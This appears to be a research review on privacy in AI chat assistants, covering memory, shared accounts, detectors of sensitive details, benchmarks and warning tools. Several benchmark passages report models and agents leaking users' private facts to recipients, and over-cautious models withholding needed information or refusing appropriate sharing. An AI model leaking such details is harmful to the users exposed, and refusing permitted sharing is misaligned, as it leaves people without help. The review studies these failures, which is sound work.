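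Two participants suggested that it is acceptable for an assistant to bring up a remembered fact when it is relevant to the task. One also wanted the assistant to explain where the fact came from and why it was mentioning it. Relevance is hard to judge in advance. Of the eight people who discussed a control for marking each message to be remembered or forgotten, four didn't want it, and one said she couldn't define beforehand when a fact would matter. Users also may not know what is in the memory. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. About a third of those users had health information stored.

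Some facts seem to need a stricter rule than relevance. One participant was content for ChatGPT to remember skin problems but perhaps not questions about gynaecological health, and another wanted it to save nothing medical. Users can't set either preference with a single switch that turns memory on or off.

### Other people's information and shared accounts

People often mention others when they talk about their own lives. In the survey, 21% of participants had discussed personal relationships with ChatGPT, and they almost certainly mentioned the other person when they did.

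A therapy patient talks about her mother without asking her mother's permission. Most people consider this acceptable because the therapist has a duty to keep it confidential. The mother had no say in the disclosure, so her protection depends on that duty, and an AI provider without it protects her much less. People may still reasonably ask an assistant how to handle a difficult mother, as they would a friend. But the user's consent to training or sharing doesn't determine what the provider may do with details about the mother, such as a diagnosis.

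The Texas case shows one way of separating the two interests. According to the National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026), Judge Dorfman protected the plaintiff's conversations with ChatGPT, which kept his thoughts private, but required him to disclose which discovery materials he had put into it. Discovery materials are documents and other evidence that the two sides have to give each other, so what he put in may have come from his opponent.

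Shared accounts raise the opposite problem, because the other person may read the conversation. A blind participant in Taheri and colleagues' study sometimes used a sibling's paid ChatGPT account. This participant would have been happy for the assistant to remember everything if nobody else could get into the account. When several people use one account, the chat list shows each of them what the others have asked, and the assistant's memory can mix up details about them. If the woman with the tremor shares an account with her husband and hasn't told him about it yet, he might ask about a sore wrist and get an answer that mentions "your tremor".

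Taheri and colleagues recommend that assistants support several distinct people under one account, though they call the proposal tentative because only a few of their interviews bear on it. Separate profiles would stop facts about one person from shaping the answers another receives, but they wouldn't keep a determined spouse out of the other's profile unless each profile also had its own login.

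### Evidence from outside the United States

The survey experiment and the interview studies all took place in the United States, where many people lack affordable therapy and health privacy law depends heavily on who holds the information. The European Union's data protection law gives health data extra protection whichever company holds it. A user's belief that the law gives medical chats special protection may therefore be partly right in the EU, though it would be wrong in the United States.

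The two British surveys of assistant users covered training, deletion and access, so they don't show whether people apply different norms to medical, legal and personal conversations. A planned follow-up to the survey experiment would compare countries. The court rulings are American, and rules on professional secrecy vary between countries, so a ruling from New York or Texas is a poor guide to what a court elsewhere would decide. Gil (2026) reported in the Israeli newspaper Globes that the dispute over privilege might soon reach Israel.

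### What an assistant would have to represent

The provider may not need a separate rule for every topic when it shares chats with others. People in the experiment disliked such sharing almost regardless of the details, and interview participants mainly wanted it to be anonymous and for a good purpose. One cautious rule for all identifiable chats would probably satisfy most of them.

In a conversation, the assistant would need to distinguish the human norm from the legal protection, because a user can be right that her symptoms deserve a doctor's discretion but wrong that HIPAA guarantees it. For a legal question, it would matter whether a lawsuit is anticipated and whether a lawyer asked for the work. Even if both were true, the assistant could say only that protection is uncertain.

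An assistant would also have to keep track of whom a fact is about and why the user disclosed it. For example, instead of only "has a tremor," its memory could record "the user mentioned her own tremor while asking whether to see a doctor." That would give the assistant some basis for leaving the tremor out of an email to her manager or an answer to someone else in the household.

The assistant can often infer the topic, the purpose and the person concerned from what the user writes, though not always correctly, but it can't tell from the text alone whether an employer, a parent or a sibling can open the account. The provider knows which accounts belong to a business and which are linked to a parent's, and could include that in the context window. The provider usually won't know about a sibling who has the password, so the assistant would have to ask or allow for the possibility.

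## Recognising a sensitive disclosure

Before an assistant or app can apply any norm about disclosure, software has to detect that the user has disclosed something. It might check for personal identifiers, sensitive topics, or details that the task doesn't need. A message can contain any of these without the others, so a detector built for one will often miss the rest.

A programmer who pastes in a file with his name and email address at the top reveals two identifiers but nothing embarrassing. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) quotes a user who asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, a sensitive question that contains no identifier. *Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) examines chats that include a request for job-hunting advice for a friend called Mark, whom Google had just laid off, although the advice hardly depends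 on his name.

The message from the woman with the tremor combines all of this. Her tremor is a sensitive topic, and the name of the warehouse helps to identify her without improving the answer. The forklift also helps to identify her, but it may be causing the tremor, so a detector that removed every identifying detail would remove the most useful fact in her message.

### What pattern matching finds and misses

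An email address has a fixed form, with an @ sign followed by a domain name. Software can find it with a *regular expression*, a formal description of a string of characters, and can find card and phone numbers in much the same way. The method is fast, and anyone can check why it flagged a particular string. Names have no fixed form, so commercial detectors add models trained to recognise them.

These detectors can mislabel what they find. When Mireshghallah and colleagues ran one of Microsoft's over real chats, none of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were bank account numbers. Most were access keys for software services, which also need protecting, so flagging them was still useful. The detector also found many names in stories, where it couldn't distinguish invented characters from real people. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), which estimates the privacy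 risk of chatbot prompts, deals with fiction in public chat collections by counting only disclosures about the user. This also excludes what users reveal about real friends and relatives.

Sensitive combinations of details are harder to recognise. A city, a rare disease and an employer may each fit thousands of people but together fit only one. *Chatbot Confessions* uses this example to explain that conventional detectors fall short because they label each item separately without assessing what the items reveal together.

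A combination of details can also reveal a fact about someone whose identity is already known. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) describes a hypothetical guest writing to the owner of a holiday let. The guest mentions a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold and a list of carbohydrates in grams. None of these is a medical term, but together they suggest diabetes.

The benchmark contains 5,000 artificial messages built around such clues. To check a group of clues, a model guesses the hidden fact, first from each clue alone and then from the whole group. The score is the model's confidence, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is certainty. Each clue must score below 0.45 alone, and the group must score at least 0.50. If there were four equally likely answers, the group would have to raise the model's confidence from 25% to at least 62.5%. Because the thresholds are close, some of the "weak" clues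 may be fairly revealing by themselves.

Detectors small enough to run on a user's own computer missed most of these groups. Large commercial models did much better, but they usually have to receive a message to check it, whereas a local detector can check it before it leaves the device. After training on the benchmark's own examples, a small model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest general model in the test. But the same process had generated the training and test messages, so the small model might do worse on what people really write. Human reviewers rarely spotted the groups without help, and users probably wouldn't either.

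Clues can also be spread over weeks. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who gives an assistant the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A later session includes a public directory which shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal that the user is going to counselling there on that date, and the assistant's memory holds all three. A detector that checks each message as it arrives would miss this, because no single session reveals it. The researchers built 288 artificial cases of this kind and asked a small model to do an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list, using one of six memory systems. Depending on the memory system, the model stated the hidden fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, although the task never required it.

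Real users seem to reveal personal details mostly through context. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), an audit of 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT, found that users rarely stated their age (1.5%), gender (0.3%) or sexual orientation (0.1%) explicitly.

### What researchers have found in chat logs

*Trust No Bot* was an early attempt to count disclosures in real conversations. It used WildChat, a collection of a million chats from people who shared them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's creators had already removed identifiers with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that relies largely on patterns. In a sample of 5,000 English chats, Microsoft's commercial detector still flagged at least one identifier in over 70%. GPT-4, used to check the same chats for sensitive topics, flagged almost 15% as mentioning something outside the usual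 identifier categories, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

The 70% figure is easy to misread because it includes the names of fictional characters and organisations. WildChat also offered free access without an account, which may have attracted people with something to hide. The study's more lasting result is that searching for identifiers finds different chats from searching for sensitive topics.

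*Chatbot Confessions* combined the two approaches on a much larger scale, using 100,342 chats that people had shared by link from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot and that had ended up in search engines or web archives. Regular expressions first replaced structured items, such as email addresses, with coded placeholders. An open model with 20 billion parameters then searched the user's side of each chat for what the patterns had missed, including illnesses, employers and revealing combinations of details. It scored each finding from 1 to 4 for how sensitive the information was, how directly it identified someone, and whether the chat contained the actual information or only referred to it. "What is the format of a social security number?" and "My social security number is..." therefore got different scores.

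The pipeline flagged 8,131 chats, or 8.1%. About three-quarters of its findings were low-risk, and location was the largest category, at 39%. The researchers left out religion, political opinions and sexual orientation because people usually reveal them indirectly, which makes them hard to assess reliably. They consider 8% a lower bound for conversations in general, since people presumably choose their more harmless chats to share.

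One of the chats rated as critical came from a man who gave his age, weight and medication and asked why he had heartburn, nausea and shoulder pain. The chat got the lowest possible score for how identifiable he was, but health information counted as critical whenever a chat contained the actual details, even if a stranger couldn't tell whose they were. That may be sensible for a link that his friends could open, but it shows how much the result depends on the scoring rules.

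The team also looked at when people disclosed things. About 2% of the chats were too long for the model to read in one piece, and 407 of these contained disclosures. Sixty per cent of the disclosures in those 407 chats came in the last quarter of the conversation. Users may grow more comfortable as they go on, much as people confide more in each other when a relationship deepens. The researchers also suggest that users may give background first and specifics later, that solving a problem may require sensitive details, and that long chats may deal with more complicated matters.

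The paper's figures give the mundane explanations some support. The last quarter of the conversation contained 65% of low-risk disclosures but 54% of high-risk ones, whereas growing intimacy should affect high-risk disclosures at least as much. Whatever the cause, a detector that read only the opening of a long chat would miss most sensitive disclosures.

Health disclosures look far more common in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) than in *Chatbot Confessions*, where the model recorded only 327 health findings in over 100,000 chats. Zaman and Hoque examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An open model from Meta sorted the chats into seven categories, from patient numbers to diet and exercise, and gave each chat a risk score. It found personal health information in 21.31% of the conversations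 and a high or extreme privacy risk in 3.62%.

Part of the gap probably arises because the donors handed over their whole histories, while *Chatbot Confessions* covered only chats that people had chosen to share. The definitions also differ. Nearly 40% of Zaman and Hoque's health disclosures were facts such as age or occupation that the user had given as background to a health question, and another quarter concerned habits such as diet and sleep. A gym routine counts towards the 21%, although few people would mind a stranger reading it. The definition behind the 3.62% is closer to what most people would call sensitive.

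Two researchers checked 200 of the model's labels and found 94% correct. They drew the sample from across the health categories, so it provides little evidence of how many health disclosures the model missed. Software had also removed names and places before the analysis, so the study probably undercounts identifying details. The reported numbers of chats with and without health information add up to 337 more than the whole collection. The breakdown by gender gives 37,828 health chats instead of 38,165. The lower figure removes the discrepancy and would make the share 21.13%, which hardly changes the result.

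### How many alarms would be false

To test the pipeline in *Chatbot Confessions*, three privacy experts read 200 of the chats and judged by majority vote that 100 were sensitive and 100 were not. The pipeline flagged 69 of the 100 sensitive chats, so its *recall* (the share of sensitive chats it found) was 69%. It also flagged 14 chats that were not sensitive, so its *precision* (the share of flagged chats that were sensitive) was 69 out of 83, or 83%.

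A warning system would be less precise in ordinary use than in the test, because half of the test chats were sensitive and far fewer ordinary chats would be. If 80 out of 1,000 chats are sensitive, roughly the share that the study flagged, the detector's 69% recall means that it catches about 55 of them and misses 25. The number of false alarms depends on the *false-alarm rate*, the share of the other 920 chats that it flags. The table compares the 14% rate from the expert test with two assumed rates.

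| False-alarm rate | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share of all chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 55 | 129 | 30% | 18% |
| 5% | 55 | 46 | 54% | 10% |
| 1% | 55 | 9 | 86% | 6% |

Even when the detector wrongly flags only 5% of clean chats, nearly half of its alarms are wrong. At 1%, about one alarm in seven is wrong.

The 14% false-alarm rate can't hold for the full collection. A detector that flags 14% of clean chats, and a larger share of sensitive ones, would flag at least 14% of the collection, but the pipeline flagged only 8.1%. If 8% of the chats were sensitive and recall was 69%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 3%.

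The most likely reason for the difference is that the 200 chats were not typical. The paper calls them a stratified sample of chats with and without privacy issues, so the team deliberately included plenty of both. For the same reason, the recall might not hold for the full collection. The experts found something sensitive in 31 of the 117 chats that the pipeline had not flagged. If the same proportion applied to all of the roughly 92,000 unflagged chats, the pipeline would have missed about 24,000 sensitive chats and found fewer than 7,000, a recall of about 22%. The paper doesn't describe how the team drew the sample in enough detail to tell whether that estimate is realistic.

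The experts also disagreed with the pipeline about what was sensitive. It flagged locations in 24 of the 200 chats, while the experts flagged them in about 12 on average, because it sometimes treated a mention of a city as a disclosure. A fair number of the location findings in the full collection, where location was the largest category, may therefore be false alarms. But the pipeline found personal details such as jobs and employers in only 40 chats, against the experts' average of 68. A colleague could recognise the woman with the tremor from her job and employer.

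A provider could reduce the number of alarms by raising them only for serious findings, such as passwords or a named person's illness. Ignoring the low-risk findings would lose little of value, but it wouldn't help with serious disclosures that the detector fails to recognise.

### Details the task does not need

Ngong and colleagues look for sensitive details that the user could have left out. They call a detail *essential* if the assistant needs it to answer the question, and *non-essential* otherwise. They count a message as private if all its sensitive details are essential. This is a simplified version of contextual integrity, with the single transmission principle that users share only what the task requires. It suits chats better than a list of forbidden topics, because it allows someone with a medical question to mention an illness.

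To estimate how often people overshare, the researchers had a large model examine 11,305 single-message conversations from ShareGPT, a collection that users had published through a browser extension. It found clear cases of oversharing in 2,849, about a quarter. The researchers then built a tool that sits between the user and the assistant. A smaller model on the user's computer works out what the message is about and what the user wants, sorts the sensitive details into essential and non-essential, and rewrites the message without the non-essential ones. The user can accept the new version, edit it or send the original.

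In an evaluation, 24 people each compared 20 original messages with their rewrites, and 76.2% preferred the rewrites. The published percentages fit 21 respondents better than 24 (16 out of 21 is 76.2%), so a few answers may be missing. More importantly, the participants judged strangers' messages without seeing the answers an assistant would have given. Someone who needs the answer might care more about a missing detail.

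In the paper's main example, a user writes that she is Jane, a single parent of two who has just learned she has diabetes and is looking for affordable treatment options. The tool marks "diabetes" as essential and "Jane", "single parent of two" and "affordable" as non-essential. It suggests asking for "advice on managing a health condition and finding treatment options for diabetes".

Removing the name makes sense, since no treatment depends on it. But Jane asked for *affordable* options, and an assistant that doesn't know this could recommend a treatment she can't pay for, so "affordable" is essential by the paper's definition. Her family situation is less clearly essential, but it might affect whether she qualifies for financial help. The rewrite also omits that the diagnosis is new, and someone newly diagnosed needs different advice from someone who has managed the condition for years.

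Removing "affordable" also adds little privacy. Once Jane's name is gone, the word reveals only that someone with diabetes is watching their spending, as many people with diabetes are. If Jane is logged in, the provider can still connect the message to her account, so even removing her name protects her mainly from other people who might read the chat later.

The automatic scoring could easily miss this mistake. One of the paper's measures of usefulness compares the essential details before and after rewriting, and a large model classifies which details are essential. If that model also misclassifies "affordable", removing the word doesn't lower the rewrite's score. In a separate comparison on 20 messages, the tool kept more useful content than the pattern-matching tool Presidio but got about the same privacy score.

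The tool also doesn't suit tasks that depend on exact wording, such as translating a contract. The team notes that it works poorly when a conversation changes purpose, for example when someone who came for practical help begins to confide.

### How well models judge information flows

Most of the recent benchmarks test a related ability, which is deciding what to tell *other people* about the user. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models memories about ten fictional users, with an average of 147 facts per user, and had them write messages to people such as a loan officer, a landlord or a doctor. The researchers measured how many of the necessary facts each message included and whether it revealed anything it shouldn't have.

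A fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it even once in the wrong setting, across all the tasks and five attempts at each. GPT-5 leaked 25% of the facts it should sometimes have withheld, GPT-4o 15% and Qwen-3 32B 69%. GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also passed on only 44% of the necessary facts, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

Counting this way produces high figures by design. A model that reveals a fact in one reply out of 100 has a 33% chance of revealing it at least once in 40 replies (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). For GPT-5, the leaked share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25% when the model did each task five times. This way of counting is fair because one letter to the wrong person can do harm, but the 25% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages contained a leak.

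The models usually recognised which subject was relevant, but not which details within it were. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. Ngong and colleagues' tool also has to distinguish necessary details from unnecessary ones.

GPT-5 also supplied the labels used as correct answers. The researchers had it play three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The test is therefore limited to fairly clear cases, as judged by one model. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used a different benchmark, partly because many labels were missing from the public release.

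*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, June 2026) moved the test to computer-use agents, which operate a person's apps for them. Of the 15 agents tested on 117 everyday tasks, 12 leaked something in more than half of the tasks, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of the tasks.

The researchers searched for situations in which other models leaked and kept the ones that produced leaks, so those rates aren't estimates for everyday use. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one task, the user asks the agent to check a to-do list and send a colleague, Nora, a status update with the remaining items. Claude Opus 4.7 sent her all 12, including the vet and the dry cleaner. A tactful human assistant would have left those out, but the instruction could be read to mean every remaining item.

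On three of the models, a simple instruction to write down who the recipient was and what would be appropriate for that person reduced leaks from 52% to 16% of the tasks the agent attempted, and the agent also completed more tasks. A separate filter model, which checked finished messages but had no information about the task, also reduced leaks, but it deleted so much that the share of usable messages fell from 63% to 23%. A detector that can identify sensitive information but has no information about the user's goal will tend to make the same mistake.

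Other benchmarks have found similar problems. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues measured violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% for agents in simulated workplaces. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reviews the benchmarks and describes a 2024 test with 44,000 artificial dialogues and emails, in which models judged information flows much better when the instructions stated the relevant norm.

Models have more trouble when the situation is unclear. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurance agent who asks an assistant to send a client's details to a coworker. Sharing them is fine if the coworker is covering for the agent during her leave, but not if the coworker only wants to gossip, and the assistant can't tell which from the request. In such cases, rewording the instructions changed the models' accuracy scores by as much as 20%, and the models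 often rejected sharing that was appropriate.

Excessive caution is a recurring problem. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, asking models to reason about privacy before answering reduced leaks in three of four small models but sometimes made them withhold information the task needed. One model's leak rate fell from 48% to 29%, but its helpfulness score also fell, from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. Further training that rewarded both discretion and finishing the task restored its helpfulness and kept most of the privacy gain. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) tests for both leaking and withholding too much in conversations between two models. Sharing is correct only if the situation calls for the information and the recipient has a proper role in it. A doctor who asks about someone's health at a dinner party would not meet these conditions, despite having a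 proper role elsewhere.

### From other people's messages to the user's own

These benchmarks are relevant to what users disclose about themselves only insofar as they test the choice of details. A model that can't tell which financial facts an aid office needs will probably also struggle to tell which parts of a medical story are necessary for an answer. For a user's own question, though, developers could check this directly by comparing the model's answers with and without a detail. For example, the warehouse's name was unnecessary if the advice about the tremor stays the same without it, but Jane needed to include "affordable" if that word changes the list of treatments.

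The leak rates are weaker evidence of how well a model can recognise sensitive details, because they measure what it writes while doing another task, not what it would recognise if asked to look for such details. A short instruction cut leaks by more than half in Goel and Gurevych's study, so the models could probably recognise more than they had acted on. A dedicated detector might therefore do better than the leak rates suggest.

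A user's own disclosure is in some ways harder to judge than the cases in the benchmarks. The benchmarks define certain facts as wrong to send, but a user may have good reasons for telling an assistant more than it needs. Someone who is frightened may want to explain her whole situation, and a model that treats this as a mistake is wrong about what she wants. The benchmarks also name the recipient, whereas a user's message goes to the provider, and perhaps later to a husband, an employer or anyone who finds a link to the conversation, without mentioning any of them.

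As a result, the woman's account of her tremor reads the same whether only she can open the chat or anyone with the link can. A good detector could find the mentions of her symptom and the warehouse, but it couldn't tell from the text whether a stranger might read them.

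## What warnings do

Suppose a detector finds the warehouse's name in the woman's message about her tremor. Whether this helps her depends on when the app tells her and what she can do about it.

A *standing notice* stays in the same place whatever the user types, like Google's request not to enter confidential information. A *just-in-time warning* appears as she presses send and points to something in that message. An *offer to redact or rewrite* appears at the same moment and also gives her a safer version to send. A *check before sharing* appears when she creates a share link, and it can cover who can read the chat, what the chat contains, or both.

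| Intervention | Does it limit what the provider receives? | Could it prevent an unwanted publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | Only if the user remembers it while typing | Only if the user remembers it while sharing |
| Just-in-time warning before sending | Yes, if she takes something out | No, but it may leave less to expose |
| Offer to redact or rewrite | Yes, if she accepts | No, but it may leave less to expose |
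| Check before sharing | No, the provider already has the chat | Yes, if she cancels or restricts the link |

In the exposures of 2025 and 2026, users had already told the assistant everything by the time they pressed Share. A warning before they sent each message could not have kept those chats off Meta's feed or out of Google's results, although it might have led them to leave out the details that identified them. The caption in ChatGPT's sharing window and the warning that Meta added later came at the right moment, as users were about to share, but they covered only who could see the chat and didn't point out anything in it.

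Most of the experiments, however, concern the moment of sending.

### Ten students and a panel

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface, connected it to one of OpenAI's models and watched ten computer science students use it. The students did everyday tasks such as summarising emails, sorting customer complaints and finding a clause in a housing contract. The researchers had put names, addresses and US social security numbers in the documents and didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy.

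In the first session, eight of the ten students pasted in the documents and showed no sign of considering privacy. Another left out the sender and recipient lines of some emails but stopped doing this in later tasks, and the tenth hardly used the chatbot. Nobody opened the settings for training or memory, although they were in the same place as in ChatGPT.

A few days later, the students did similar tasks with a privacy panel. When they pressed send, software in the browser held the message back and searched it for six kinds of identifier, including phone numbers and dates of birth. If it found any, the panel listed them beside the chat and let the students replace each one with a label, a fake value or, for addresses and dates of birth, a vaguer version. The students could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

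Three students removed everything the panel listed, five removed some of it and two removed nothing. Four also began cutting details out by hand before sending. They mostly considered whether the chatbot needed the detail. One student reduced addresses to the state and postcode so that the chatbot could still estimate travel times. Another was usually happy to share names but removed them because it took only a click.

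The panel always came second, so practice may explain some of the change. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because the four who cut details by hand started only after they had seen the panel. A bigger problem is that the researchers supplied the documents, and a student may be more careless with an invented social security number than with her own. One admitted she was warier about her own details than about other people's. But people who paste a contract or a batch of emails into an assistant at work are often handling other people's details, so the carelessness may be realistic for that kind of use. The participants were ten computer science students from one university, which is too narrow a sample to show how common the carelessness is.

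The panel also had buttons for two of ChatGPT's settings, training and memory. Eight students looked at them and five used at least one. One student said she would opt out of training but changed her mind after reading the explanation copied from ChatGPT, which stressed the benefits of staying in. Another opted out, switched off memory and then stopped removing identifiers because he trusted the company not to train on his chats. Opting out doesn't stop a provider from storing a chat, so he had replaced one protection with a narrower one.

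### What the students remembered

In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), the same ten students answered a survey at least a week before the first session and another at least a week after the last. In the first survey, all ten knew they could leave sensitive information out, but only three mentioned masking particular details, for instance by typing a placeholder for a name. In the second, all ten mentioned masking.

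The students learned less from the parts of the panel that they only had to read. Two opened its questions and answers about privacy, and one of them read some of the text. Their ideas about what counts as sensitive hardly changed. Two students had mentioned the training setting before the study, and only one did afterwards.

The first survey suggests that standing notices may not help much. These students could already explain why people should protect sensitive information from chatbots, yet most of them pasted it in anyway once they had a task to finish. A permanent notice would have repeated what they already knew while they were thinking about something else. The panel added a reminder at the right time and an easy way to act on it. It is not known whether the students now mask names in their own chats, though one said she had started to.

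### Tools that change the message

Rescriber is a browser extension that highlights personal details in a message to ChatGPT and offers to replace each one with a placeholder or a vaguer phrase. Someone planning a day in New York might replace her street address with "near Central Park". When the answer arrives, the extension puts her original details back on her own screen. Rescriber resembles Ngong and colleagues' rewriting tool, but the user decides about each detail separately.

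Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Rescriber*, had 12 ChatGPT users try two versions of a tool that detects personal details, one using GPT-4o and the other using a small model that can run on a home computer. In about 84% of attempts, users were still satisfied with the answer. In those attempts, they removed an average of 8.0 details with GPT-4o and 4.1 with the small model, but they rated the two versions similarly, including on how well each reduced unnecessary disclosure. The small model's ratings were slightly lower on two of the four questions, and 12 people are too few to establish that the ratings were really equal. But the gap in ratings was much smaller than the gap in protection, probably because users can't easily see what a detector has missed.

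Chong, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Casper*, built an extension that automatically replaces names and addresses with invented ones. If a message is about a medical or legal matter, the extension shows a pop-up that the user must acknowledge before sending. The team tested the software on 4,000 prompts, all written by a GPT-4 model, and recruited no users. Casper recognised 96.6% of the medical prompts and 83.2% of the legal ones. One of the medical prompts asked how treatments for adult and teenage acne differ, which reveals almost nothing about the person asking. The test measured how well Casper recognises a topic, but not whether the warnings would have left anyone better off.

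Hadi Nezhad and colleagues describe a tool called CLEAR, which identifies sensitive details in a message, summarises the relevant parts of the provider's privacy policy and explains what could go wrong. It is the only one of these tools aimed mainly at what users believe. Someone who thinks that deleting a chat erases it at once could learn otherwise from CLEAR, while Rescriber would only help her send fewer sensitive details. CLEAR's designers found that it improved users' understanding of data practices and risks, but they didn't systematically examine whether the improvement lasted.

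### Checking a transcript before passing it on

The experiment closest to a check before sharing used interview transcripts instead of share links. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's transcripts went straight to the researchers. The second group could edit their transcripts first. The third could edit theirs with the help of a model that underlined identifying details and suggested a placeholder or vaguer wording for each.

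People who had the model's help removed 41.2% of the identifying details. Those who edited alone ended up with 2.6% more than they started with, partly because some of them expanded their answers. Yet both groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, and the quality of the answers was similar in all three groups. An "edit before sharing" button on an assistant would probably achieve little unless it also pointed out the identifying details.

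Even with help, people who had disclosed the most identifying details removed the smallest share of them. The top quarter had about 13 each and removed 36%, while the bottom quarter had between three and four and removed 62%. Someone about to share a very long chat might do better to share only the answer she wants her friend to see.

The participants don't seem to have been anxious to hide these details from the researchers, since everyone in the two editing groups later agreed to hand over the original transcript as well. Li and colleagues think the suggestions worked partly by making people aware of the details and partly by making the details easy to remove. The second explanation fits this behaviour better. People might be more careful with a page that strangers could open.

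However, the interviewees knew who would read their transcripts, so the experiment tested whether people can clean up a text for a known audience. Many of the people who ticked ChatGPT's box may have been wrong about who could read their chats. The woman with the tremor still wouldn't know that anyone can open her link if the name of the warehouse were underlined.

### The same warning again and again

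The tools were new to the people in these experiments. In everyday use, the same panel might appear hundreds of times, and people tend to stop noticing a signal they see often, especially if it has usually been irrelevant. Psychologists call this *habituation*. The studies were too short to measure it, but two of the ten students found the panel tedious at times within a single session, particularly when it flagged things they didn't consider sensitive. A participant in the Rescriber study regretted having to interrupt his habit of typing, pressing enter and typing again.

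False alarms make this worse. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless chats, then under the earlier assumptions someone who starts five chats a day would see roughly 180 alarms a year, more than 80 of them false. Casper checks every message, so it could interrupt more often. In testing, it wrongly detected a medical topic in 4.2% of harmless prompts and a legal topic in 5.8%. If those errors didn't overlap, a person who sends 20 harmless messages a day would have to dismiss two false warnings a day, or about 60 a month, and a correct warning would look the same as the false ones.

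Some of the students wanted the panel to remember their choices, so that it could always mask social security numbers and never ask about first names. This would reduce interruptions, but a choice that suits a cover letter may not suit a letter about a divorce. Interrupting people only when they share a chat would also limit repetition. Most people share far fewer chats than they write, so a check at that point can require more attention without people tiring of it as quickly.

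### When nothing is flagged

A tool that points out some risks may give the impression that it has found them all. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested this by designing their panel to ignore financial and health details. The panel had a note at the bottom saying that the list might be incomplete. Only one of the ten students looked for details the panel had missed. Four others noticed such details, for instance a bank account number, or realised there might be some, but did nothing about them, although two of these four praised the note.

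The result shows that the panel didn't teach the students to search for themselves. It doesn't show that the panel made them careless, because most of them had left everything in during the first session too and had hardly any caution to lose. To find out whether people become less careful when there are no warnings, researchers would have to study people who are already careful.

Three students made the more worrying mistake of thinking at first that the panel had already removed the details it listed. Anyone who presses send believing this discloses details that she thinks are gone. A clearer label would probably fix this problem. One student proposed "Select an option" in place of "Anonymize all".

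A tool can also lose users when it misses something. One man in the Rescriber study noticed that the extension had missed a detail he expected it to find, and said that it immediately lost "all of its reputability" with him. But people can only react this way to omissions they notice, and the participants' similar ratings for the two versions suggest that they don't notice many. A provider that judged its warnings by user satisfaction could therefore easily keep a poor detector.

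### Warnings that stop people from asking

Chong and colleagues give an example of a message that needs a topic warning: "I feel dizzy and nauseous in the morning at the 10th week." The message contains no identifier for Casper to replace, so it can only warn the user to reconsider. If she decides not to send the message, she protects her privacy but still doesn't know whether the dizziness is dangerous.

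A warning about an identifier carries less of this risk. The woman with the tremor can leave out the name of the warehouse and get the same advice, but she has to mention the tremor to get it. A topic warning is therefore most likely to deter people from saying what they need to say.

None of these studies measured how often that happens. The students worked on tasks the researchers set, so they had no symptoms of their own to hide. Li and colleagues placed their check after the interview, which kept warnings out of the conversation, and they mention "chilling effects" as a risk of reminders during a chat.

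In the Rescriber study, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to bring a real prompt. Many had used ChatGPT for things like legal questions about their families or medical arrangements, but felt uncomfortable showing those prompts in a recorded session and brought something with less personal information. The researchers weren't looking for this effect, but it hints that people might also share less if warned that human reviewers may read their chats, although a reviewer they never meet is easier to forget than a researcher on a video call.

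Warnings might also have the opposite effect, since someone who learns that she can ask about her symptom without giving her name may feel freer to ask. One Rescriber participant removed some health information from a prompt, expected a worse answer and was surprised to find it much the same. Her experience doesn't show that leaving out health information is safe in general, because a patient may not notice that an answer lacks a caution that applied to her.

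Researchers could measure deterrence by randomly showing people with a health question a topic warning, an identifier warning or no warning. They would then count how many people left out the main symptom or gave up, and ask doctors to judge the advice the rest received. If they counted only the identifiers removed, a warning that made everyone give up would look completely successful.

A general warning might alert someone describing abuse at home to the wrong danger. Her partner may know her phone's passcode or use the same account, and he is a more immediate threat than a company's reviewers. Telling her how to remove the chat from the visible list would probably help her more than telling her that the message is sensitive, and it gives her less reason to stop writing.

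### The app's warning and the assistant's

In all of these studies, the warnings appeared in the interface. An assistant could also give a warning in the conversation, for instance by saying that it doesn't need to know where the user works. None of the studies compared the two, so for now any comparison relies mostly on reasoning about how each kind of warning works.

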